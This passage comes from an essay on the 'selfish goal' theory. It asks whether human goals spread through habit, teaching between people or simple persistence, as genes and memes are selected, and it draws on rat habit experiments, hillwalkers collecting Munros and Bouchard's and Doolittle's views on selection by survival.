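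Psychologists probably also don't need to take the goal's point of view to explain the smoking. Biologists need the gene's point of view to explain the poison in a mouse's sperm, but smoking becomes more frequent because a reward system that evolved for other purposes responds to nicotine. Psychologists would need the goal's point of view only if smoking became more frequent by some route that bypassed reward.

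Habits come closest to replacing copying. In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Adams then made the pellets unattractive by following them with a drug that caused nausea. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less when he returned them to the lever, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Repetition had apparently made the behaviour independent of its reward, though researchers have had trouble producing the same effect in people. However, the rats no longer seemed to be pressing to get a pellet. If a goal is a representation of a desired end-state, the habit had kept itself going after the goal was gone.

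### Goals that people teach one another

Repetition multiplies a goal only within one person, but people also pass goals on. Some hillwalkers, for example, aim to climb all 282 Munros, the Scottish mountains over 3,000 feet high. Hugh Munro published the first list in 1891. Archibald Robertson is usually credited with being the first to finish it, in 1901, and several thousand people have done so since. Each walker got the goal from other people or their writing, and can pass it to others.

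Goals like this can be memes, and they can meet the requirements that a private craving does not. The copies form lineages, since a walker who takes up the goal may later recruit a friend. They also inherit differences. Some walkers set out to climb the Munros in a single trip, others to include the lower summits nearby, and people who learn the goal from them take up the same version. Some versions may attract more recruits than others, and these could also drain their carriers' savings or damage their knees.

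A taught goal spreads according to how many people each carrier recruits, so completing it matters only if that affects recruitment, and may even be a disadvantage. Suppose people talk about a goal only while they are pursuing it. A challenge that takes two years and inspires 0.2 recruits a year will produce 0.4 recruits per carrier and die out. One that takes twenty years and inspires only 0.1 a year will produce 2 per carrier and spread. Selection among taught goals could then favour goals that people finish slowly or never finish. If completing a goal made people famous, and their fame attracted recruits, selection might favour completion instead.

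People may also take up goals without knowing whether those goals have made anyone better off. Zheng and colleagues cite one experiment in which imitation could account for about 62 per cent of people's choices of strategy, and another in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what they earned. That makes sense in everyday life, where a colleague's marathon medal is easier to see than the state of their marriage. Goals that people pursue in public therefore spread more easily, for reasons that have little to do with their value to those who adopt them.

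But as Merker noted in his commentary, only some goals spread in this way. A baby doesn't learn from its parents to want milk, and a person who has not slept for two days wants to sleep without being taught to. Other goals are partly learned. A child may learn from her family to want chocolate cake rather than rice pudding on her birthday, but she doesn't learn from them to be hungry. By Sperber's third condition, only her preference for chocolate could be a copy.

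Adopting someone else's goal may also involve less copying than it seems to. In 2004 Henk Aarts, Peter Gollwitzer and Ran Hassin had students read about someone whose behaviour implied a wish to earn money. The students then worked faster on a task if finishing it would give them a chance to earn money, but mainly if they were short of it. The story may only have triggered a goal they already had, as hearing laughter can trigger laughter. The experiment also relied on subtle prompting, and effects of that kind have often failed to replicate.

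Teaching therefore makes the comparison work for goals that are also memes, but memes were already candidates for selfishness. Huang and Bargh meant their theory to cover goals in general, including unconscious ones that evolved before people had language. People are least likely to have learned those goals from one another.

### Lasting without multiplying

A goal might also succeed just by lasting. Some philosophers and biologists have argued that natural selection can work through survival, without reproduction. If they are right, a goal that stays in one person's mind for fifty years could be a product of selection even if nobody copies it and that person never achieves it.

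The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that evolutionary success is the persistence of a lineage, and that leaving many offspring is only one way to persist. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, which sends up new trunks from its roots. A single aspen in Utah, named Pando, has about 47,000 trunks. It is hard to say whether Pando has had thousands of offspring or has merely grown, but biologists can still ask why it has survived for thousands of years when other aspens have died.

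Ford Doolittle, a biologist who wrote about selfish DNA in 1980, later came to a similar view. The Gaia hypothesis holds that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. In 1981 Doolittle objected that selection could not have produced such a system, because the Earth has no offspring and does not compete with other planets to leave descendants. In 2014 he argued that differences in survival might be enough for selection. If some living systems regulate themselves in ways that help them last, those systems will be the ones that remain, and they will have had more time to acquire further ways of lasting.

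Survival alone can increase one kind's share of a population. If 1,000 objects each have a 10 per cent chance of breaking every year, and another 1,000 each have a 1 per cent chance, about 122 of the first kind and 818 of the second will remain after twenty years. The durable kind's share has grown from 50 to 87 per cent although its numbers have fallen, as in the example of the famine. The replicator equation describes this change too, with negative growth rates.

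Survival is much less effective at producing something new. Suppose an object needs two rare changes to become very durable, and each change happens to one object in a thousand. Among 1,000 objects that cannot multiply, about one will undergo the first change, and it has a one in a thousand chance of undergoing the second. If that object could first leave 1,000 copies of itself, about one of them would probably have both. As Doolittle points out, an object that lasts longer has more chances to change, which reduces this disadvantage, but without copying, an improvement stays in the one object where it happened.

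Persistence can nevertheless affect which goals a person has. Someone might adopt ten goals a year that each last one year, such as redecorating a room, and one goal a year that lasts twenty, such as learning to speak Italian well. After twenty years, they would have ten short-lived goals and twenty long-lived ones at any time. Long-lived goals would make up two thirds of the total, although they were only one in eleven of the goals adopted. This could be why people's ambitions so often seem to be ones they have failed to achieve.

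Lasting longer does not give these goals an interest in lasting. Granite weathers more slowly than many limestones, so it may eventually make up more of a region's exposed hills, but nobody infers that hardness is good for the granite. Dawkins's definition of welfare as chances of survival would apply to granite, as it does to anything that can survive. The definition explains something about genes because selection has accumulated their effects on survival and copying over many generations. Granite is hard because of how it formed, and the goal of speaking Italian lasts because Italian takes a long time to learn.

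A goal could have effects that keep it active. Someone who wants to be rich may raise the target with every pay rise and so never reach it. If people kept only the goals whose targets moved in this way, one could say that those goals had survived because their targets moved. But that would lead us to expect goals that stay unfinished, whereas the selfish goal theory predicts that an active goal will reorganise a person's thinking in ways that help complete it.
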